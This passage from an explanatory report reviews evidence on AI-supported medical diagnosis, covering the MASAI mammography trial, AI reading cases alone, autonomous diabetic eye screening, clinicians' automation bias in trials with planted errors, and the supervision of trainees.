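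The trial randomised 105,934 women, 19 of whom were excluded from the analysis. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the main result, published in the *Lancet* in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

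| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial did not measure the time saved, but at 50 readings an hour, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours.

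### What the main MASAI result means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It was designed mainly to test whether reducing the radiologists' work would lead to many more interval cancers, and the researchers decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%.

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial met its target because the upper end of that range is just below 20%. But the range also includes zero change, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

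Some of the press claimed that AI reduced interval cancers. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* presents the central estimate as an established effect. The 12% is a difference of about 11 women, with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction non-significant, though the panel still expects AI-supported reading to have a role in future screening.

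Among interval cancers, AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours (38 against 48) and 27% fewer of the non-luminal A type (43 against 59), which tends to be more aggressive. These differences are encouraging because an interval cancer matters more if it is large or aggressive, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results.

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screen, interval cancers should have fallen much further. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screen, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman is overdiagnosis, but it raises measured sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one.

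The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not grown into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. About half of these were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is most likely. The next screening rounds will be more informative, because if AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, women in the AI group should then have fewer of them.

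### What MASAI cannot show

The specificity of 98.5% is the combined result of the software and the radiologists. The trial's safety analysis, which covered the first 80,000 women, allows a rough estimate for the software alone. Of 39,996 women in the AI group, 2,875 had a score of 10, and radiologists found cancer in 208 of these. If every score of 10 had led to a recall, the specificity would have been about 93%, and the programme would have recalled more than three times as many women as it did.

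Radiologists also rejected most of the software's strongest warnings. It marked 490 mammograms as highest risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the warning was obviously false. They recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

A tool with a specificity of 80%, like the one in the worked example, would send about 20% of mammograms to a second radiologist instead of 7%. The programme would still save about 40% of the readings, because a false alarm adds only one reading here, whereas it would lead to a recall if the software decided alone. But the radiologists would find cancer in about one in 40 of the high-score mammograms instead of one in 14. They might stop taking the score seriously, or they might recall many more healthy women. MASAI's results don't show which would happen, because the trial tested only one tool, and a fairly specific one.

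The trial can't show what would happen without a human reader either, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The group with scores of 1 to 7 seems the obvious place to try software alone, since the radiologists found only 6 cancers among its 30,464 women. However, radiologists reading alone also acted on symptoms women had reported, such as a lump, which led to 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. Software that analyses only the image doesn't have this information, so a programme that removed the radiologist would need another way to act on it.

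In MASAI, experienced radiologists at one centre did all the reading, using images from one make of mammography machine. The software has also been updated since. A Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, found that a newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update would probably have sent more cancers to two readers, but no more of the interval cancers, which radiologists find hardest to detect.

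### Leaving some cases to the software

A programme can save more work if no radiologist reads the mammograms that the software rates as safest. Radiologists read the rest and remain responsible for every recall. Nobody can catch the software's error if there is a cancer among the unread mammograms.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows how many cancers the software might miss. The researchers ran it on old Norwegian mammograms and counted the cancers that radiologists had found at the time on mammograms the software would have cleared. The table's last column is calculated from these counts and covers only the mammograms added at each step.

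| Share cleared by AI | Cancers lost, of 5,977 | Mammograms per lost cancer in the added group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 | 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 | 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 | 460 |

Software misses very few cancers when it clears the half of screening exams it rates safest. Raising the share it clears from 80% to 90% saves only a fifth as many readings as clearing that first half, and adds about ten times as many missed cancers.

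These counts leave out the 1,812 interval cancers, which radiologists had already missed. At the 70% level, the software would have cleared the mammograms for 625 of them. Leaving those mammograms unread would not make the programme worse than it was, but it would remove any chance of a more alert reader finding the cancers.

A Spanish trial has since tested the idea. It included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024, according to the Institut national du cancer, and compared the new method with standard double reading of the same women's mammograms. In the new method, the software removed the low-risk mammograms and radiologists read the rest with its help. About two-thirds of the mammograms needed no radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and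 Digital Tomosynthesis* reports a 63.6% reduction in workload, much larger than in MASAI. Because two radiologists also read the mammograms that the software had removed, the trial could detect some of the errors that would stay hidden in routine use.

Software can be useful in this role even if it is less accurate than a radiologist overall. Ridley's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier German study in which the software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. When the software cleared only the mammograms that were very likely normal and assisted radiologists with the others, sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%. The study used old mammograms, and the software's developer took part in it.

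Sarah Verboom's team at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands let the software make some of the recalls too. Their model estimates the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is, because a neural network can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. The software decides whether to recall the woman when the uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read the mammogram as usual when it is high.

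RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a test of a hybrid strategy on 41,469 Dutch mammograms from 2003 to 2018. Half of the mammograms were used to set the limits and the other half to test the method. The software decided 38% of the cases. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 for double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7.

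Cancer was about as common in the cases that the software decided as in the others, so low uncertainty does not mean that the woman is healthy. In the cases it decided, which nobody else would see, the software's sensitivity was 85.4%, slightly lower than the 88.9% for two radiologists. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, describes one such error. A 52-year-old woman had an in situ cancer that one radiologist had missed and the other had found. The software confidently rated her mammogram as normal, so with hybrid reading she would not have been recalled.

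The software also raises false alarms. It would have made about 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom suggests that radiologists could look at these cases too. With roughly 24 recalls per 1,000 women in total, this would add very little work and restore the human check on false alarms. It would not help the woman in Allegretto's example, because radiologists would still not check confident negatives. Doing so would mean reading nearly all of the mammograms again.

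The method's benefit is also uneven. Younger women with dense breasts more often had an uncertain result, so they would still have two readers while other women had none. The evidence so far comes only from old mammograms, and Verboom's team plans a study in current practice.

### Software as the only reader

The breast screening unit at the University Hospitals of Derby and Burton, a British hospital trust, tested whether a commercial program was ready to read cases alone. Between December 2023 and March 2024, the unit ran the program on 9,547 cases. Two radiologists still read every case as usual, and the program's results did not affect the women's initial screening result. The unit then reviewed the cases where the program and the radiologists disagreed.

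AuntMinnieEurope reports that the program flagged 13.6% of the women, whereas the radiologists recalled 3.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the radiologists' figure comes after their consensus discussion, and the unit usually flags 5–5.5% before it. The program missed 8 of the 91 cancers that the radiologists found, and both radiologists had flagged 7 of those 8. The team concluded that the program was unreliable and "not safe to be used in clinical practice".

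In Stockholm, the software missed 23 of 269 cancers (8.6%) when it read alone. This was almost the same as the 8.8% in Derby and Burton, yet the Swedish researchers judged it non-inferior to two radiologists. The software added more in Stockholm, where it found 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed. In Derby and Burton, reviewers looked at 1,135 cases that only the software had flagged, recalled one woman, and found no cancer.

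The British result may slightly understate the program's accuracy, because the same unit that had cleared these women also judged the program's flags, and any cancer the reviewers dismissed would appear only later. In the British study of first and later visits, an AI reader correctly identified 25% of future interval cancers on mammograms that radiologists had cleared. Even so, the false alarms would be a serious problem. According to Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader*, Shama Puri and her colleagues wrote in *Clinical Radiology* that unchecked recalls would overwhelm the clinics that do further tests, while checking them would require many more consensus discussions.

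If software read alone, technical faults would also affect patients directly. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British programme where the software would have recalled 48.3% of women at the manufacturer's cut-off. Local adjustment reduced this to 13.0%, but an update to the mammography machines then roughly tripled it. A radiologist would soon notice that the software was flagging more than a third of the women. A fault that made the software clear too many women would be much harder to notice without a second reader.

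In March 2025, AuntMinnieEurope reported that the UK National Screening Committee, which advises the country's health services, did not consider the evidence strong enough to use AI in the NHS breast screening programme. MASAI's main result has since filled one important gap in the evidence, but only for software that works alongside radiologists. In September 2026, Ciurescu and colleagues supported using AI as a second reader or to sort cases, but not to replace the radiologist.

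### Autonomous AI in diabetic eye screening

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, uses autonomous AI. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the clinic acts directly on the software's result. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018, after a trial with 900 participants at ten primary care sites.

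Other safeguards take the place of the clinician's check. The software rejects photographs that are too poor to analyse, and staff can then take new ones. If those are also rejected, the patient needs a referral, because a rejected photograph is not a negative result. A clinic that sent these patients home would miss disease even if the software made no errors.

Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, who examines them to confirm or rule out the disease. Fullscript gives a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% for one such system. At those rates, if 10% of patients have the disease, the software would flag 168 of 1,000 people, 87 of whom would have it. The specialist would clear the other 81, so a false alarm usually leads to one unnecessary appointment.

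The specialist never sees the 13 people whom the software missed. Their main protection is another screen, normally a year later, and retinopathy often develops slowly enough for this to help. But if the software missed the damage because of some feature of the person's eye, it may miss it again.

IDx-DR's authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. People with symptoms such as blurred vision or floaters should see a specialist instead, since a negative result could falsely reassure them. The software looks only for diabetic retinopathy, so it can report a negative result when a clinician examining the same photographs might notice signs of another disease, such as glaucoma. Patients therefore need to know that the test does not replace a full eye examination.

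## How well clinicians catch wrong AI outputs, and what helps

Outside diabetic eye screening, most uses of diagnostic AI rely on a clinician's check. Whether this check makes patients safer depends on how many of the tool's errors the clinician catches and how many of its correct results the clinician changes to wrong ones.

### A simple model of a check

Let *e* be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong. The clinician corrects a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *o* of the correct outputs. The error rate after the check is

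*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*

The first part covers the AI errors that the clinician doesn't correct, and the second covers the errors that the clinician adds. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and the clinician corrects 60% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct outputs. The final error rate is 8.5%, only slightly lower than the AI's 10%. The table shows how the same clinician would do with a better and a worse tool.

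| AI's own error rate | AI errors let through | Errors added by the clinician | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 15.5% |

The clinician's check halves the error rate of the worst tool but nearly triples that of the best one. It lowers the error rate only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *o*, where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the chance that the clinician corrects a wrong output, and *o* is the chance that the clinician overturns a right one. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, *c* must be more than nine times *o*. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, *c* must be more than 49 times *o*.

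In practice, *c* and *o* would change. Clinicians who work with a very accurate tool will probably overturn fewer of its outputs, but they may also catch fewer of its rare errors.

The formula also gives all errors equal weight, although a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. In the example of 10,000 people with a prevalence of 1%, suppose clinicians check only the flagged cases, with the same *c* and *o*. They reject 1,188 of the 1,980 false alarms, but also about 5 of the 95 true alarms, which doubles the number of missed cases from 5 to about 10. A programme should therefore measure missed cases and false alarms separately.

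Automation bias lowers *c* because it can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or overlook something the tool did not flag. Helping clinicians tell wrong outputs from right ones is a better remedy than telling them to be more suspicious, which leads them to overturn more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

### Wrong suggestions and missing marks in mammography

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from AI, but the researchers had prepared them and deliberately gave wrong ones for 12 of 40 mammograms. The first two rows of the table give the results as reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), and the last row applies the formula above.

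| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Overall error rate | 38% | 36% | 29% |

The AI suggestions alone had an error rate of 30%. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, by about one percentage point, and even they gave the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion.

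The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. A real product with an error rate of 30% would soon lose its users' trust. The radiologists also read no mammograms without AI suggestions, so the results don't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have misjudged anyway. And a wrong category does not always change the woman's care.

A newer study, described in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), used real software and did include unassisted readings. Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham and his colleagues tracked radiologists' eye movements as they read 60 mammograms. The software had missed a cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in another 14.

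Radiologists who used the software found 39% of the cancers it had missed, while those who read without it found 71%, a difference of four or five of the 14 cancers. Radiologists using the software also moved their eyes to new spots slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Taib's team concludes that they searched less because the software had marked nothing. The difference in eye movements is small compared with the difference in the share of cancers found, so some radiologists may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark.

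When the software wrongly marked healthy women, however, radiologists using it did better than those reading without it, correctly clearing 39% of these women rather than 21%. They still wanted to recall about 61%, so what Hall describes as good judgement in the face of false alarms was good only by comparison. Since unassisted readers did even worse, the harmless findings that the software wrongly marked were evidently ones that people also find suspicious.

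The study was small and tested one company's software, and the radiologists had little experience working with AI. They also saw far more AI errors than they would in routine screening. A tool with a sensitivity of 95% would leave 5 of 100 cancers unmarked. If the study's percentages held in routine screening, radiologists would find three or four of those five without the software and about two with it. The loss is small relative to all cancers, but radiologists still read the unmarked images in order to find these cancers.

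### Planted errors in written diagnoses

Physicians also follow wrong advice when they diagnose from a written case history. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in *NEJM AI*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to question them and how to judge their answers.

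Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. The other group received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases. Other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

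The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered the scores on the other three by about 28 points. The first choice would then have been right in about 62% of the cases with errors, close to the 60% assumed for *c* in the model. But some of these physicians never saw the wrong advice, because they were free to ignore ChatGPT and only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

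The trial can't show whether training helps, because both groups had the same training. It also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given.

### Does it matter that the advice came from AI?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not a bias towards machines. A physician who received the same wrong opinion from a respected colleague might have done just as badly.

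The trial can't resolve this objection, because its two groups received advice of different quality from the same source. In a direct test, two groups would get the same wrong diagnosis, with one told that it came from AI and the other that it came from a colleague, and a third group would get no suggestion.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) comes close to providing the third group. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and suggested possible diagnoses, which the doctors could see in some consultations but not in others. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistake as the assistant without having seen its suggestions.

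When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see its suggestions and in 38.8% of those where the doctor could not. Roughly two-thirds of the matches that looked like deference would therefore have occurred anyway, because the cases were hard and led doctors and software to the same wrong answer. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The study was small, and at least one researcher was affiliated with the assistant's maker, but it shows why an experiment needs readings without AI before anyone blames the AI for an error.

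Evidence on whether people give extra weight to advice from a machine is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved their estimates about 30% of the way towards another person's advice. In a study of general practitioners who estimated cancer risk with AI, the figure was about 54%. The tasks differed, so the comparison only hints that people give machine advice more weight. However, epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a review in which most studies of algorithmic advice found an aversion to it, especially among experts.

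The objection about the cause therefore stands, but it does not make the clinician's check any more reliable. A hospital needs to know whether wrong outputs get through, whatever the cause. The cause does affect the choice of remedy. If any plausible wrong statement misleads physicians, warning them about AI will help less than giving them something else to check the statement against.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

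A clinician who settles on a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer forms at least one opinion without its influence. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether this order leads to better diagnoses. Seventy American physicians worked on written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own assessment with the physician's and criticise both.

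One group of physicians saw the AI's output before answering. The other group wrote down their own answers first, using ordinary reference sources, and then consulted the AI and could revise them. On average, the first group scored 85% and the second group scored 82%, up from 75% before consulting the AI.

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference. The group that saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, by 8.9 points.

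On this evidence, deciding first does not raise the average score. However, the AI alone averaged 87% on these cases, so a physician who copied all its answers would have beaten both groups. Deferring to the AI can produce a high average score when the AI is usually right, but deciding first is meant to protect the few patients for whom it is wrong. Nobody planted errors in this trial to test that. Everett and colleagues report that physicians who had already decided lowered their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases after consulting the AI and raised it in 36%, so people can still exchange their first answer for a worse one.

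In the same trial, physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. According to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the researchers had instructed the system to analyse the case before considering the physician's opinion. Yet in 48% of a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI had not seen the physician's answers, this happened in only 3% of cases.

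A physician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore leave the first opinion out of the prompt. Barish, Auerbach and Ranji (2026), in *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, likewise advise hospital doctors to start with their own thinking, and to ask the LLM to argue against their leading diagnosis if its answer fully matches their own. This expert advice is sensible, but Barish and colleagues have not tested it.

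### Accuracy and confidence signals

If clinicians knew which outputs were doubtful, they could spend their time on those. A second trial with planted errors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a signal meant to flag doubtful outputs. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained the planted errors.

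Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced the rating by averaging the judgements of three LLMs from different model families. The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

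This trial is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies, because it included errors to catch and a comparison group that faced the same errors. The traffic light also avoids the weakness of simply urging suspicion, since it can signal when to accept a recommendation as well as when to doubt it. But the true benefit could be very small, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure.

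The benefit may also be smaller in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three LLMs had no particular tendency to make the same mistakes. An LLM's natural errors often come from a misleading case or from gaps in the medical literature, which can mislead several models at once. The traffic light would then be green for a wrong answer. A trial with natural errors would show how often this happens.

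A tool's own confidence is a weaker signal, because neural networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers. Clinicians' confidence is no better as a signal. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who felt more confident while working with AI relied on it more. In the Everett trial, nearly all the physicians agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses, including many who saw them only after deciding.

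### Explanations

Many newer LLMs can show step-by-step reasoning, which a physician might use to find the mistake. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* with 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels of experience. Each physician diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from their admission records. For each patient, the physician gave one diagnosis without help, a second after seeing ten suggestions from an LLM, and a third after reading the model's reasoning.

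Less experienced physicians improved with this help, but specialists did not improve significantly. When the model's list did not include the right disease, physicians' answers often failed to improve or got worse, even though all the physicians had written down their own diagnosis first and could read the reasoning. Because the reasoning always came last, its effect can't be separated from the effect of looking at the case for longer.

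An explanation adds little if it rests on the same misreading as the answer. Software that mistakes a growth plate in a child's elbow for a fracture will describe a fracture in its explanation too. The explanation may also not match the answer, as when ChatGPT-4o circled the wrong places in the Singapore study of elbow X-rays.

Explanations are more useful if they point to something a clinician can check elsewhere. A physician can check "the calcium is high" against a laboratory result, and a radiologist can look at the marked area of an X-ray. Barish and colleagues recommend checking an LLM's specific claims, such as diagnostic criteria, against a trusted reference. A fluent argument with nothing to check may only make a wrong answer more persuasive.

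### Training and time

The physicians in Qazi's trial had twenty hours of training, but errors planted in the AI's recommendations still misled them. They might have done worse without the training. To find out, researchers would have to give the same flawed recommendations to trained and untrained physicians.

Learning on the job may matter more than taking a course. A meta-analysis of experiments found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which re-analysed all 74 studies, argues that this result is too pessimistic because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. People in many clinics also have little chance to learn. A radiologist who accepts a wrong negative result may never hear about the cancer that another hospital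 diagnoses a year later. Telling the person who checked the result about such outcomes would at least show which kinds of error get through.

Checking also takes time. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The experts had limited time for half of the images. AI made their estimates more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong AI estimate.

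Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse because experts in a hurry moved further towards the AI's number. More time may therefore reduce the damage from a wrong output without reducing the number of experts who follow it. The experiment was online and tested only one narrow task.

Hospitals that buy AI to save time have a reason to keep clinicians' checks short. If properly checking each of the 2,075 people flagged in the screening example takes five minutes, the programme needs about 173 hours of clinicians' time. One-minute checks would save 138 of those hours, but might leave clinicians time to do little more than read the AI's answer.

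### AI that reviews the clinician's decision

The roles can also be reversed, so that the clinician decides and the AI checks the decision for mistakes. If the AI fails to respond, the clinician's decision stands. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in a large randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

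Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere, provided the care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the AI and 51 to work without it. As an officer typed notes into a patient's electronic record, GPT-4o compared the diagnosis and treatment with the rest of the record. It displayed green for no problem, yellow for a minor problem and red for a critical one. The officer could accept or ignore the advice.

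The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital transfer, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The results make a reduction that large unlikely, but the AI may still have prevented a few failures per 1,000 patients.

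The documented quality of care did improve. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, experts more often rated the diagnosis and the treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had used AI, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because officers could copy the AI's text into the records that the experts judged. Agweyu and colleagues also point out that many patient outcomes in primary care depend partly on what happens outside the clinic.

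An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 91.8% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. That is far more than the 23.2% in which officers ignored the advice completely, so the panel must also have objected to many of the partial responses.

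These officers often gave too little weight to good advice, whereas the radiologists in the mammography studies trusted the software too much. Reversing the roles thus protects patients from some AI errors, but it also means that officers ignore some correct warnings. Automation bias can still occur, because a green signal on a wrong diagnosis can reassure an officer just as an unmarked mammogram can reassure a radiologist. The panel's review of red alerts did not cover those cases.

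### Do clinicians and AI together beat the better of the two?

Studies can easily show that clinicians do better with AI than without it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87% when clinicians had AI assistance, although the overall difference was not statistically significant. The harder standard is whether the clinician and AI together also beat the AI alone, because if the AI alone would have done better, the clinician's check made the result worse.

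*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, by Peng Liu, Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), applied this standard to 52 clinical studies. According to the abstract, which Fitton (2025) reproduces on a health information forum, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together rarely achieve "full complementarity". A Hindustan Times opinion article, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, gives figures for an unnamed analysis of 52 studies, probably the same one. In that analysis, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI pairs did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

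Liu and colleagues also found that clinicians gained more from seeing the case and the AI's output together than from deciding before they saw the output. The Everett trial similarly found a small advantage for seeing the AI's opinion first. Both results are weak evidence of how often clinicians catch the AI's errors, because agreeing with an AI that is usually right raises average performance.

In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, physicians who could consult GPT-4 but gave the final answer themselves scored 76% on written cases. Physicians without access scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the physicians who used it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and narrowed the gap by having the AI compare its reasoning with the physician's, but their physicians still did not outperform the AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*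 (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of LLMs and likewise found that clinicians working with a model did not always do better than the model alone. It describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

These comparisons favour the AI in one respect, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. In a clinic, the physician must do this before they or the AI can make a diagnosis.

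The result also depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. According to epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that working together helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. This is apparently the meta-analysis that the researchers on human learning re-examined. The model of a check helps to explain the finding. When the AI is rarely wrong, a person has few errors to correct and many correct outputs to wrongly change. A person who is better than the AI at the task is also more likely to recognise its mistakes.

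People and AI can still do better together if they make different mistakes and someone combines their answers well. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of several people and several AI models made the most accurate diagnoses, because people were often right where the AI was wrong, and vice versa. The study used only written cases. The people and the software reached their answers independently, as they did in the Stockholm screening study. A clinician who starts from the AI's answer may repeat its mistake.

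### Who is fit to verify an AI output

A verifier should be able to reach the diagnosis without the tool. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without software. When the software marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as clearly normal fell from 63% to 23%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63%. The figures are rough because each group had only 30 readings, but they are consistent with Dratsch's results. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on AI.

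Experience is not enough, however. The very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study still followed many wrong suggestions, and the radiologists in Taib's study also had long experience of mammography. Experience may help more against false marks than missing ones, because the expert can examine a false mark and reject it. To find an unmarked cancer, the expert has to search the whole image as carefully as if there were no software.

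The verifier also needs evidence other than the AI's output, such as the original image, an earlier one for comparison, a laboratory result, or the chance to examine the patient again. A senior physician who receives only an LLM's summary of a case can judge whether the LLM's conclusion follows from the summary, but not whether the summary left out an important symptom. A junior doctor with the full record may notice the omission. Where possible, the verifier should also form an opinion before seeing the AI's, have enough time, and be free to overrule the tool without justifying every disagreement.

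The clinicians who benefit most from AI are often the least able to check it. Liu and colleagues found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and in the study of rare blood diseases, specialists did not benefit significantly. A hospital without a children's radiologist has the most to gain from software that reads children's X-rays, but nobody on site can reliably tell when the software is wrong.

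Having the doctor on duty sign off does not solve this problem. Such a hospital can send doubtful images to a specialist elsewhere, or use a confirming test that doesn't depend on the local doctor's skill at reading images, such as the laboratory test in tuberculosis screening. Neither safeguard helps patients whom the tool wrongly clears unless the hospital also sends some apparently normal cases for review.

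## Supervising students and trainees who use diagnostic AI

Students and many trainees can't yet reach a diagnosis without diagnostic AI, so they are poorly placed to verify its output. When they use it, a teacher has to check both the output and how they interpret it.

### How teachers use diagnostic AI

The simplest use of diagnostic AI in teaching is to give feedback on image reading. A student marks what looks abnormal on an image and then compares the marks with the software's. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a small trial in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify findings on breast ultrasound. Those who practised with software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

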